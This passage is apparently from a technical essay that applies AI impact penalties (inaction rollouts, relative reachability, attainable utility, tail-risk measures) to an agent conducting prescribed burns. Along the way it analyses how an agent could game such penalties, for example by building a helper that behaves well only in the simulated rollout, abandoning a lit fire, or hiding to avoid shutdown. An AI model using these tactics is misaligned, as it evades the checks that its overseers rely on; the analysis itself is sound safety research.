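In an inaction rollout, the agent lights the plot and then does nothing, so if the agent is also the crew, nobody fights the fire. Every burn in fuel with m = 1.5 then has an expected loss of 584 plots, whether the agent's water tank is full or empty. The penalty is lower for damp fuel, since the expected loss at m = 0.8 is only five plots, but preparing well does not reduce it.

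Lindner and colleagues compare this to an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing. Almost any jump looks dangerous if the agent does nothing once in the air. They suggest developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy.

Real burns support their objection. On January 7, 2026, fire from a burn in a Texas wildlife refuge crossed onto private land, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Bahia Grande Unit 10 Declared Wildfire 2026*. The fire covered 188 acres, and local fire departments and the Texas Forest Service helped put it out. Even for this burn, one of the few that escaped, a forecast that assumed no response would probably have overstated the damage.

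If the agent continues its own policy, which includes a competent crew, the expected loss falls from 584 plots to about one, assuming the crew performs. If there is a 1% chance that the crew fails completely, the expected loss is about 7 plots, and at 10% it is about 59. The penalty then depends mainly on the agent's estimate of its own reliability.

The Hermits Peak burn shows how such an estimate can fail. The U.S. Forest Service found that the crew planned to stop lighting and put the fire out if conditions went outside the prescription. But according to the Office of the Governor of New Mexico, managers had approved the plan in 2019 and re-approved it each year without adjusting for the long drought. The planners had also used a fuel model that didn't match the fuel on the ground, which led them to miscalculate the backup they would need. A rollout of the plan under the same assumptions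 would have simulated a milder fire than the real one and ended with the fire contained.

An inaction rollout would have used the same fuel model, so it would also have been wrong about the fuel, but it would not have depended on the backup crews. In general, inaction rollouts assume no help, so they protect against the causes of escape that GAO grouped under staffing and carrying out the plan, but not against a wrong fuel type or a bad weather forecast. Rollouts of the agent's own policy are exposed to all of these mistakes, but their predictions are much closer to the usual result, a burn that stays inside its boundary.

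### Plans that the agent doesn't keep

Changing the rollout policy doesn't necessarily give the agent a reason to mop up. Suppose the agent plans to put out the remaining heat, so the penalty for lighting the plot is only 0.01 points. Once the plot is alight, mopping up still loses it 0.1 points and walking away loses it nothing, so an agent that makes a new choice at each step will walk away. An accurate rollout would include this, making the penalty for lighting the plot 5.8 points. The agent therefore needs some way to commit to its plan to mop up.

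Lindner and colleagues would keep inaction as the rollout policy for the baseline, which creates another problem. Suppose the agent waits ten steps for the wind to drop before it burns its plot. At each step, the future under the agent's policy includes the burn, but the baseline future does not. The agent is therefore penalized repeatedly for the same plot, and it could reduce its total penalty by lighting the fire immediately in a strong wind. Using the agent's policy in both futures removes this incentive.

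A third option is to assume a fixed routine. Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing the passive policy with a known safe one, even if it is not the best. For a burn, the rollout could assume an ordinary crew that patrols and mops up to a set standard, and sometimes fails. The agent then couldn't lower its penalty by overestimating its own skill. But the designer would need to know how often ordinary crews fail in each kind of fuel and weather, and the escape records are too sparse to show this.

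Any rollout policy that differs from what the agent really does also leaves a loophole. *(In)action rollouts* considers an agent that builds a helper able to detect whether the agent is following the rollout policy. The helper behaves well in the rollout and is almost unconstrained in reality. The equivalent on a burn would be a sprinkler that switches on only when the agent stops moving. The inaction rollout would show a small fire, but the real agent would keep moving and the sprinkler would stay off.

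### Chaos and single futures

Randomness in the rollouts can also add to the penalty. Suppose lightning has just ignited a distant plot, and the agent takes one step to the left. The fire has a 42% chance of going out by itself and a 58% chance of burning everything. If the model simulates one future with the step and another without it, using separate random draws, the outcomes differ 49% of the time. The average difference is about 485 plots, so the agent loses almost five points on average for a step that had no effect on the fire.

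Using the same random draws in both futures works as long as the agent's action doesn't change them. But in a chaotic system, a tiny disturbance eventually changes the weather and where an ember lands. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the penalty then discourages every action. If the designer lowers the scale factor until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. Better forecasting makes this problem worse because the agent can predict more of each small action's consequences.

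They add that a large penalty for actions with unpredictable effects does little to hinder ordinary work if the environment is highly sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon. Lighting dry brush is unusual for most robots, but it is the main task of an agent that conducts prescribed burns.

### Comparing probabilities

Comparing probabilities, as recommended by Armstrong and Levinstein and also by Lindner and colleagues, avoids this problem. The agent's step to the left leaves the chance of losing the landscape at 58%, so the step incurs no penalty. If the agent lights a second fire, the chance rises to 83%, and the expected loss rises by about 243 plots.

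One of Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas sets the penalty equal to the largest change in the probability of any outcome:

R = max |P(outcome, AI on) − P(outcome, AI off)|

This formula handles the step to the left well, but it doesn't account for how bad an outcome is. Adding a 10% chance of losing one plot gives R = 0.10, while adding a 1% chance of losing all 1,000 plots gives R = 0.01. For fires, the measure needs to weight outcomes by their size.

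Armstrong and Levinstein also considered comparing summaries of the two distributions, such as their means, variances and peaks. They warned that an AI might reshape the world for its own goal while leaving these statistics looking normal.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) compare distributions in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife is a set of grid puzzles in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. To score an agent's side effects, they run the board for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, and do the same for a board on which it never acted. They work out how often each type of cell occupies each position on each board. For each type, they then calculate the *earth mover's distance* between the two boards, which is the least work needed to turn one pattern of densities into the other by moving cells. They use this score only to test agents,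 not to train them.

The method smooths out random flickering. When Wainwright and Eckersley compared two boards with no agent on either, the remaining difference was about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. But they took all 1,000 samples from a single continuous run, which works because most patterns on their boards settle down or keep cycling through similar states. They note that the board's small size also limits the effect of rare structures that generate endless new patterns.

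A burnt landscape doesn't settle into such a cycle. The later samples in a run all show a standing forest if the fire goes out early, or ash if it spreads, so a designer would need many separate runs to estimate the probability of each result. If a burn has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the landscape, there is a 37% chance that it won't do so in any of 1,000 runs.

### Averages and rare large fires

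Even when the designer knows the probabilities exactly, very different risks can have the same average. The firebreak burn in the narrow gap had a 0.58% chance of escaping and burning all 1,000 plots, which is 5.8 plots on average. A sloppy burn that always scorched 5.8 plots beyond the line would have the same average.

A measure called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) separates them. It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%.

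| Loss outside the plot | Mean | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 plots every time | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.58% chance of 1,000 plots | 5.8 | 116 | 580 | 1,000 |

An agency that only wants to minimize the total area lost over thousands of burns should use the mean. A tail measure is more suitable if one huge fire does more harm than many small fires that burn the same total area, as may happen when a fire threatens a whole town or water supply. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general reason for using tail measures, which is that a policy with a good average can still have a small chance of causing large losses.

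A tail measure doesn't have to rule out burning. Without the firebreak, there is a 2% chance of a wildfire that destroys 1,000 plots, so the mean loss in the worst 1% of years is 1,000. With the firebreak, the worst 1% consists of the disastrous escapes and some wildfires that destroy only 300 plots, so the mean loss is about 700. The burn improves the tail as well as the average, provided the designer measures the tail of each future and then compares the two. But in the worst 0.1% of years, the landscape is lost with or without the firebreak.

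Choosing how far into the tail to look is difficult. GAO's 43 escapes came from about 50,000 burns, with an average loss of 1.8 acres per burn. All 43 fall within the worst 0.1% of burns, so the mean of that group is the overall mean multiplied by 1,000, or about 1,800 acres. At this level, CVaR ranks kinds of burn in the same order as the mean, as long as their escapes are equally rare. To distinguish a typical 68-acre escape from a catastrophe, a designer would have to look at roughly the worst one in 10,000 burns, which is five burns in a decade.

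Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, address this shortage of data with *extreme value theory*. They fit a curve to all losses above a fairly high threshold and use it to estimate rarer, larger losses. When they trained agents to limit financial losses, the agents that used this method lost less in extreme scenarios than agents trained directly on the worst cases.

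Fire sizes may be too heavy-tailed for the method. The fitted curve has a shape parameter ξ (xi), and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. CVaR is finite only if ξ is below 1, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin's way of estimating the curve requires ξ below 1/2. The square-root rule for wildfire sizes corresponds to ξ = 2, which is above both limits. A lognormal distribution would be easier to handle.

Discounting can also undo the benefit of a tail measure. Moghimi and colleagues show that discounting and attitude to risk interact. In a small grid with six possible targets, each combination of three attitudes to risk and two ways of discounting led to a different choice. For the 90-day holdover fire, discounting by 0.996 per hour before measuring the tail shrinks a loss of 1,000 plots to 0.17. A measure of the worst 1% of outcomes would then score an escape that scorched a single plot on the first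 day as worse than a fire that destroyed the whole landscape three months later.

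## Relative reachability applied to a spreading fire

Relative reachability measures what the agent can no longer bring about, whether the loss involves plots, vases or barns. The designer therefore doesn't need to know in advance that plots are what matter, which a count of burnt plots requires.

### Reachability, unreachability and relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues start with the reachability of one state from another. Suppose the agent is in state x, drops its task and tries to get the world into state y as quickly as possible. If this takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is

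R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

The maximum is over all policies, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γᵣ applies to the time needed to reach y, so states that take longer to reach have lower reachability, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With γᵣ = 1 the measure is undiscounted, and R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y.

The simplest deviation measure built on this is *unreachability*, which depends only on whether the agent can still get from its current state s to the baseline s′:

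d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

There is good reason to keep the initial state reachable. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that an agent that can still reach its initial state can have destroyed only a limited amount of value under the designer's true reward function. But they add that an agent often cannot preserve this ability, and it cannot do so when clearing brush with fire. Once the agent has irreversibly burnt its own plot, the reachability of the baseline is 0 and the measure is at its maximum of 1, so burning the other 999 plots does not increase it.

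Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix this. It looks at every state x in the set of all states S, and averages the reachability that the agent has lost:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Krakovna explained the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021) in terms of degrees of irreversibility. A box pushed against a wall can still be moved to many places, while a box pushed into a corner is stuck. It may be impossible to fully reverse either push, but pushing the box into the corner rules out more states.

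### Two plots

Krakovna and colleagues work through an example with two vases, which carries over directly to two plots. There are four states: both plots standing, only plot 1 burnt, only plot 2 burnt, and both burnt. Suppose that burnt plots never recover, that the agent can burn either plot whenever it likes, and that both are standing in the baseline. The undiscounted scores are:

| Plots burnt | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
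|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Relative reachability also penalizes burning one plot in place of another. If plot 2 burns in the baseline but the agent has burnt plot 1 instead, the score is 0.25, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only plot 2 is burnt.

### A thousand plots

With 1,000 plots there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹. After b plots have burnt, the agent can reach only the states in which all b of those plots are burnt, which is a share of 2⁻ᵇ. The rest are lost, so

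d = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

The planned burn of a single plot scores 0.5. Two burnt plots score 0.75 and ten score 0.999, so an escape over the whole landscape adds slightly less than 0.5 to the score of the planned burn. The score rises with the size of the fire, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but it almost stops rising before the fire is large enough to worry a crew.

Suppose the agent earns ten points for clearing its plot, β is 10, and the penalty applies once, after the fire is out. The planned burn adds 5 points to the penalty and the first plot beyond the line adds 2.5 more, so the agent has a strong reason not to let anything escape. But once seven plots have burnt, losing the other 993 would add only 0.08 points, and the agent won't give up 0.1 points to save them. An average fire with m = 1.5 has reached about eight plots by step 3, when a crew of four could still put it out easily.

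Larger planned burns make the problem worse. Suppose the agent can prevent an escape over the whole landscape by giving up 0.1 points to mop up. If the planned burn covers up to six plots, some value of β makes the agent both light the fire and mop up. At seven plots no value does, because the agent mops up only if β is above 12.8 but won't light the fire if β is above about 10.

The measure also encourages gambling if the agent averages the penalty over possible outcomes. The agent then prefers a 40% chance of losing the whole landscape (an average penalty of 0.7) to scorching one extra plot for certain (0.75). Crews that light a burnout do the opposite, deliberately burning some land to protect much more.

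Earlier fires also lower the score. If w plots have burnt in the baseline, burning b others scores only 2⁻ʷ(1 − 2⁻ᵇ). After lightning burns ten plots, an agent with an inaction baseline and β = 10 could burn everything else with a penalty of less than 0.01 points. A designer could correct this by averaging only over states reachable from the baseline, but a single fire would still score 1 − 2⁻ᵇ.

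### More detail and less control

The calculation assumes that each plot is either burnt or unburnt. Describing the plots in more detail makes the score level off even faster. If a plot can be in any of ten conditions, from old forest to ash, and only ash is possible after a fire, one burnt plot scores 0.9.

Krakovna told AXRP that the description of the state should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. That would keep the measure from counting the positions of molecules. But a description that records the forest next door only as burnt or unburnt can't distinguish a small escape from a large one.

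The calculation also assumes that the agent can burn exactly the plots it chooses. Suppose instead that the brush is so dry that any spark burns all 1,000 plots. From an intact landscape, the agent can then reach only two states, intact and completely burnt. Burning everything makes only the intact state unreachable, which is one state out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the score is practically zero. Partly burnt landscapes don't count as losses because the agent could never reach them. A fire that nobody can control therefore scores far less than one that the agent can steer plot by plot.

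### Forest that grows back

Real burnt land usually recovers. If the forest returns after 80 years, the agent can restore any plot by waiting, so undiscounted reachability counts the loss as zero even if all 1,000 plots burn. The score for a destroyed landscape therefore falls from almost 1 to 0 if the model includes regrowth, however slow.

With discounting, a state counts as less reachable the longer it takes to reach. In Krakovna's example, an agent that breaks a vase can mend it, so the intact vase is still reachable, but less so than if the agent had walked around it. The next table applies this to vegetation, with one time step per year. Each entry is 1 − γᵣⁿ, the reachability lost when a burned plot takes n years to grow back.

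| Discount factor per year | Brush, 5 years | Forest, 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.99 this is an improvement, because the planned burn no longer scores nearly as high as the worst possible outcome. Suppose the agent plans to burn ten plots of brush surrounded by 990 plots of forest, and burning takes no time compared with regrowth. The planned burn scores 0.05, and an escape over the whole landscape scores 0.55.

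The score still levels off within the forest, though. The first forest plot to burn raises it from 0.05 to 0.30, which is half of the total increase. All the plots recover at the same time, so an intact landscape is 80 years away whether one forest plot has burnt or all of them. If large burns recover more slowly than small ones, for example because seed has to travel further, discounting would reflect some of the difference in size.

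As with rollouts, the answer depends heavily on the discount factor and the length of a step. Krakovna and colleagues used γᵣ = 0.99 and γᵣ = 1 in their experiments. With daily steps and γᵣ = 0.99, even brush that grows back in five years counts as a permanent loss. Their agents also learned reachability from the transitions they had seen, starting by assuming that no state was reachable from any other. An agent trained that way would treat the loss of a forest as permanent until it had seen a burnt one grow back. Overestimating permanence is a fairly good mistake for a safety measure, but the agent would also make it about burnt brush.

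### Weights on states

All states count equally in the formula, although people care much more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. In her interview, Krakovna said a useful impact measure probably can't be independent of human values. She thought those values could enter through the weights and through the features used to describe a state.

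Lindner and colleagues use the example of a chemical plant to show the danger of leaving values out of an impact penalty. If the penalty depends on the total mass of waste, the agent may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. A penalty for a burn has the same problem if it counts a plot with houses the same as a plot of empty brush.

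Weights can distinguish the houses from the brush, but they don't automatically make the score depend on the size of the fire. Suppose people say they value the intact landscape, and the designer puts all the weight on that state. Any permanent loss makes it unreachable, so the score is 1 whether one plot is lost or a thousand, as with plain unreachability. Moving the weight to the state in which only the planned plot is burnt helps a little, because the planned burn then scores 0, but every escape still scores 1, whatever its size.

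Some weights do make the score proportional to the loss. One such choice gives equal weight to 1,000 states, each with a different plot as the only one still standing. Burning a plot rules out one of these states, so b burnt plots score b/1,000. But people asked to name the states they value would not pick ones in which all but one plot has burnt. The weights that give a sensible penalty therefore do not describe which states are good, and it is hard to see how ordinary human feedback would find them.

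### Counting feature by feature

A more direct repair is to measure reachability separately for each feature of the environment. For each plot, the designer checks whether the agent could still reach a state where the plot is standing and one where it is burnt. Burning the plot permanently rules out one of the two, which gives a score of 0.5. If b of 1,000 plots burn, the average score is b/2,000. With β = 20, the agent loses 0.01 points for each burnt plot, whether it is the first to burn or the last.

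*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) uses a similar count in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Its method looks for plans whose final state differs from the initial state in as few facts as possible. Such a count grows with the number of burnt plots, but it ignores whether a change is reversible. As Turner and colleagues note, penalties on changes of state penalize moving a box as much as wedging it into a corner. Reachability by feature avoids this because it adds no penalty for moving a box that the agent can move back.

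Someone has to supply the features, however. Krakovna and colleagues objected to feature-based methods for this reason, since impact penalties were originally meant to spare the designer from listing features. A designer might list trees, houses and fences but forget the soil's ability to absorb rain, which mattered a great deal after the Hermits Peak fire. Adding up features also ignores how they depend on one another, so losing the last ten plots of an animal's habitat counts no more than losing the first ten.

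Krakovna and colleagues describe another variant, intended for large state spaces, that gives partial credit for getting close to a state. If δ is the distance between the closest state the agent can reach and its target, the undiscounted reachability of the target is e^(−δ). Suppose δ is c times the number of plots that differ. The score for b burnt plots then becomes

d = 1 − ((1 + e⁻ᶜ)/2)ᵇ

With c = 0.001, one plot scores 0.0005, ten score 0.005 and all 1,000 score 0.39, so the score is nearly proportional to the number of plots. With c = 1, ten plots already score 0.98. The designer still has to define the distance between states, and a poor choice of scale brings back the original problem.

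A designer could avoid listing features by counting reachable states on a logarithmic scale. Each burnt plot halves the number of reachable states, so it would add one bit to the penalty. This measure is closely related to empowerment, which Amodei and colleagues considered. Krakovna and colleagues rejected a penalty on lost empowerment because it doesn't detect when an agent swaps one loss for another. An agent that burns a plot with a house on it to save an empty one leaves as many states reachable as if the empty plot had burned, so it incurs no penalty.

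### Rewarding future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues approached the problem from the question of why side effects matter at all. Their answer was that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. They therefore reward the agent for remaining able to complete an unknown future task. In an environment without chance events, the extra reward is

β · D · Σ F(i) · γ^max(n, n′)

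F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. The agent would need n steps to complete task i from the current state, and a reference agent would need n′ steps from the baseline. Because the formula uses the larger of n and n′, the agent gets no credit for doing better than the baseline. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at each step before that.

Each task in the paper is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely. The expression γ^max(n, n′) equals γⁿ′ − max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0). With an inaction baseline, the agent can't affect the first term, and the second term is the loss that relative reachability measures. The two methods therefore reward the same behaviour, and the future-task version levels off just as quickly.

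One advantage of the factor D for a burn is that a constant deviation gives the same total penalty however long the agent takes to finish. The original penalty applies again at every step, so an agent with an inaction baseline can reduce its total penalty by ending its work early, when it should be watching for smoke.

Thinking in terms of tasks also explains why the score levels off. A task drawn at random from all states specifies the condition of every plot and requires about half of them to be standing, so one burnt plot rules out half of these tasks. Most things people want from a forest are less demanding. The next table shows the percentage of future tasks a fire rules out, grouped by what the tasks require.

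| Plots burnt | An exact pattern for all 1,000 plots | Ten particular plots standing | One particular plot standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 65% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simple tasks are enough, because an agent that spares each of two vases can also do a task that needs both. The same reasoning favours tasks about single plots over tasks that specify the whole landscape. An agent can complete a single-plot task by reaching any one of a set of states, and Krakovna told AXRP that the approach can accommodate tasks of this kind.

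Someone still has to choose the tasks and their probabilities. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning them from human feedback, and Lindner and colleagues consider the need to specify them an unsolved problem. A list of tasks about timber and hiking would have left out Las Vegas's water supply. It also matters whose tasks they are. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define side effects by their effect on the agency of other agents in the same environment. On that view, a burnt barn is a loss to the neighbour even if the agent would never have used it.

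Chance events can also cause interference, because the proof that the method avoids it covers only deterministic environments. Suppose the future task needs a standing forest, a lightning fire has a 42% chance of going out by itself, and the model draws the outcomes for the agent's forest and the reference forest separately. If the agent does nothing, both forests survive 18% of the time. If it puts out its fire, both survive 42% of the time, so interfering more than doubles its expected reward. As with the inaction baseline, the remedy is to use the same random draws for both forests.

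### Computing it

Relative reachability requires calculating how reachable each state is from every other. Twenty plots have about a million states and a trillion pairs of states, and each additional plot quadruples the number of pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation isn't practical for anything more complex than a small grid. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

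They propose using a set of representative states, and in the 2020 paper they sample ten possible future tasks. Sampling works well when a side effect rules out a large share of tasks, but less well for the single-plot tasks that make the score proportional to the fire's size. A sample of ten such tasks has a 90% chance of missing a ten-plot fire completely, although drawing new samples during training would average out some of the error.

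*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes learning a single quantity that tends to rise when something irreversible happens, and penalizing the agent for each rise, instead of comparing pairs of states. The total penalty for a fire can keep growing after the first few plots burn, but it depends on what the agent saw in training. The method also has no inaction baseline, so it would penalize the agent even for a fire started by lightning.

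Feature-by-feature reachability takes much less computation when the features are independent, since 1,000 plots need only 1,000 checks. Fire makes them dependent, because whether one plot can stay standing depends on whether its neighbours are burning. More recent work has tended to build on attainable utility, which needs only a chosen set of reward functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, discusses both measures but extends attainable utility.

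## Attainable utility applied to a spreading fire

Relative reachability depends on which states the agent can still reach, whereas attainable utility depends on how much reward it could still collect under reward functions that the designer supplies in addition to the task. Turner and colleagues call these functions the *auxiliary set*. For a burn, one function might give a point for every step in which the neighbour's barn is standing, and another might give a point for every step in which the creek runs clear. The agent never receives these points, but it estimates how many it could collect if it tried, and it loses some of its real reward when an action changes the estimates.

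### The formula and its scale

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that function as well as possible. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty adds up the changes over the whole set:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Turner and colleagues divide this by a scaling term, the total the agent could collect after a no-op:

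SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent's reward for each step is then

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward and λ does the job that β did in earlier formulas. Relative reachability is a special case. It has one auxiliary function for each state, which pays only in that state, and it counts only losses.

The first formula takes absolute values, so it penalizes gains as much as losses. This means the agent loses points for hiding to avoid shutdown. On a burn, the same rule discourages some sensible preparation. If lightning might strike at any time, filling the water tank raises the number of plots the agent could save, so the agent loses points for filling it.

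The scaling term is there because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both PENALTY and SCALE, so the agent's behaviour does not change. Suppose the landscape has 1,000 plots and the designer supplies one auxiliary function per plot, each giving one point for every step in which its plot is standing. From an intact landscape, the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE is then the share of plots that the agent can no longer keep standing. With λ = 10, the agent is penalised 0.01 points for each lost plot and 10 points for the whole landscape, the same penalty per plot as in the comparison of baselines.

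Scaling the penalty creates two problems, however. The penalty for losing everything is λ whatever the size of the landscape, so in a forest of a million plots, an escape that burns 1,000 of them adds only 0.01 points. The scale also shrinks as plots burn, which raises the penalty for each remaining plot. In a landscape of 1,000 plots, burning half of them one at a time, with every fire contained, adds 6.9 points in total, while burning the same 500 plots in a single blaze adds 5. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, which would keep the penalty per plot constant if the mild action always had the same impact.

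### The perfect firefighter

Each Q assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal perfectly from the next step onwards. This is why, in Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1 when calculated without a rollout. It is 1 for any discount factor γ, even though the full effect of staying on, 1/(1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

A newly lit fire has the same structure. Suppose the agent can put out four burning plots per step, like the crew in the running example, and that discounting is weak enough to ignore. When the agent lights its plot, the penalty depends on how many plots a perfect firefighter could still save. That number is 999, so the penalty is 0.01 points, even though the agent may not intend to fight the fire. If it walks away, its behaviour has the same effect on the fire as a no-op, so the stepwise baseline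 adds no further penalty, even at the step when the fire becomes too large to stop. The whole landscape can therefore burn while the agent is penalised for the loss of only one plot.

In an inaction rollout, the agent does nothing for some number of steps after lighting the plot and only then starts to fight the fire, which it does perfectly. The next table shows the penalty for lighting the plot at different lengths of delay, based on the average growth curve for m = 1.5.

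| Steps of inaction | Plots burning when firefighting starts | Plots lost in the end | Penalty with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 28 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 87 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 17.1 | 1,000 | 10 |

Between six and seven steps, the fire passes the containment threshold of 12 burning plots, and the penalty rises more than elevenfold. A count of burnt plots rises much less, from 32 to 49. The attainable utility penalty therefore rises sharply when the loss becomes unavoidable, long before most of the land has burned. Fire agencies use a similar test to declare a wildfire, since the NWCG conditions also depend on whether a crew can still contain the fire.

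Attainable utility also makes a short rollout horizon less of a problem. At step 9, where Turner and colleagues made their comparison, a plain count gives 113 plots, while attainable utility gives all 1,000. The horizon still matters for fires that start late. If the comparison is at step 9 of the episode and the agent lights its plot at step 3, only six steps of inaction remain, and the penalty is 0.87 points.

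In reality, the expected loss would climb over several steps instead of jumping, because some fires pass 12 plots by step 5 and others have gone out by then. It would level off at 584 plots, the average for an unattended fire.

Where the jump occurs depends on the agent's skill. An agent that could put out 20 plots per step could still stop the average fire at step 9, after losing about 150 plots, so its penalty at ignition would be about 1.5 points instead of 10. Both agents behave identically up to that point, and neither has to plan to return, but the stronger agent's penalty is smaller because the measure is based on what an agent could do.

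In practice the agent has to learn the Q values, and Turner and colleagues note in their later paper that the learned values are substitutes for the optimal ones. An agent that has never practised firefighting will not expect to save much, so it will overestimate the harm of a small fire. An agent that has practised only in damp brush will expect to save too much, much like the Hermits Peak planners, whose fuel model did not match the fuels on the ground.

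The inaction baseline makes a rollout less necessary. It compares the agent's abilities at every step with those it would have in a landscape it had never touched, so from step 7 the agent would lose 10 points per step, which it could avoid by putting the fire out earlier. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses points for extinguishing its own fire. The scaling term makes this penalty much larger at step 6, the last step at which the fire can be stopped, because a no-op then leads to the loss of everything and SCALE is very small. With γ = 0.996 and no rollout, the agent would lose more than 200 points for saving the landscape at that step.

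### A thousand separate rescues

So far, the agent has been able to protect a plot only by putting out fires, so the best response is the same for every auxiliary function. Now suppose the agent can also soak a single plot enough that it will not burn. The best response for the barn's plot is then to go straight there and soak it, and the best response for any other plot is to go and soak that plot instead.

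Each Q covers a different imagined future, but the formula adds them as though the agent could have all of them at once. At step 9, the fire has reached 113 plots, and the agent could probably still save any one of the other 887. The penalty would therefore count little more than the 113, or about 1.1 points, even though the agent could save only a few of those 887 before the rest burned.

A single auxiliary function that rewards the total number of plots standing avoids this, because the best response must divide the agent's effort among the plots. At step 9 it would give a penalty of nearly 10 points. The total would not show which plots were lost, so a designer who cared about particular buildings would have to give them extra weight.

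### Random auxiliary rewards

Using one auxiliary function per plot requires the designer to know that plots matter. Turner and colleagues wanted to avoid that requirement, so in their experiments they drew each auxiliary function at random, giving every state an independent reward between 0 and 1. They reasoned that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. Turner said on AXRP that an agent that dies can't pursue any goal, while one that gets faster can probably pursue most goals better. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

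How such rewards respond to a fire can be worked out under four assumptions:

- The rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
- Travel takes no time, so the agent can move to any reachable state immediately.
- The agent can stay in whichever state it chooses.
- Burnt plots never recover, and the agent can burn exactly the plots it wants.

The agent then collects, at every step, the highest reward among the M states it can reach. The probability that all M rewards are below some value x is xᴹ. The expected value of the highest is the integral of 1 − xᴹ from 0 to 1, which is

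1 − 1/(M + 1) = M/(M + 1)

With 1,000 plots, M starts at 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and each burnt plot halves it.

| Plots burnt | States still reachable | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | Almost 1 |
| 500 | 2⁵⁰⁰ | Almost 1 |
| 980 | 1,048,576 | 0.999999 |
| 990 | 1,024 | 0.999 |
| 995 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 999 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

With λ = 10, the penalty for burning 990 of the 1,000 plots is about 0.01 points, the same as for burning a single plot when each plot has its own reward function. Drawing more random functions does not help, because it only brings the average closer to these figures.

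This is almost the reverse of relative reachability, where the first burnt plot gives half of the maximum score and the last few hundred add almost nothing. Both results follow from the first burnt plot ruling out half of all states, so that half of the random reward functions lose their best state. Relative reachability counts every lost state, while attainable utility counts only the difference between the best state and the best one remaining, which is almost as good because so many states are left.

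A more detailed state description weakens the measure further. If the state also records the agent's position, and there are 1,000 possible positions, the agent can still reach 1,000 states in a completely burnt landscape. The expected reward is then 0.999, so destroying everything loses the agent about 0.01 points.

Random rewards have an advantage over relative reachability when the brush is so dry that any spark burns everything. If the agent's position doesn't count, it starts with two reachable states and ends with one, so its expected reward falls from 0.67 to 0.5. Relative reachability scores such a fire at practically zero.

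The assumption about travel time matters most. If reaching a state takes many steps, discounting favours states close by, and a fire around the agent can remove most of the good states nearby. In Turner and colleagues' small grids, low discount factors made the auxiliary values depend so strongly on the agent's immediate surroundings that moving was enough to incur a substantial penalty. The calculation therefore applies to large landscapes that an agent can cross quickly compared with its horizon, and it can't be used to infer what their agents did.

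Turner later recommended choosing the auxiliary goals less randomly. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that goals about the position of every molecule in a room would be useless, and that goals about temperature and pressure would be better. Turner replied that he would want neither, and would instead write the auxiliary goals in the same format as the task reward, which usually refers to objects. The brush-clearing agent's task reward depends on the condition of one plot, so following this advice again gives one function per plot and a penalty proportional to the size of the fire.

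The 2019 paper also suggests taking auxiliary goals from the agent's earlier jobs. A factory robot that had learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets could use those skills as its auxiliary set when it received a more ambitious task. It would lose points for anything that interfered with them, without a designer having to list the ways that could happen. A forestry robot that had learned to harvest timber would similarly count a burnt stand as a loss, but it would count damage to a town's water supply only if one of its earlier jobs had involved clean water.

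### Losses that fall on others

Attainable utility measures what the agent can do, but fires mostly harm people, including neighbours who had no part in the burn. In his post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner himself describes side effects in terms of what *we* can attain.

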